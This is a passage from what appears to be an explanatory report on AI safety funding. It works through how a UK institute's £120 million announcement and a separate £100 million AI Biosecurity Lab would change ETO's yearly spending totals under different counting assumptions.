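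The UK institute's additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 without a stated period, creates the same problem on a larger scale. If a fifth went to cyberattack evaluations, ETO's yearly total would rise to $126 million if all the money were counted in one year, or $102 million if it were spread over four years.

The announcement also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News. ETO probably wouldn't count a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, because it normally excludes the use of AI to solve safety problems in other fields. But someone adding up announcements about AI risk might include it. Counted in full, the lab would add $134 million, more than one year's funding for all six programs.
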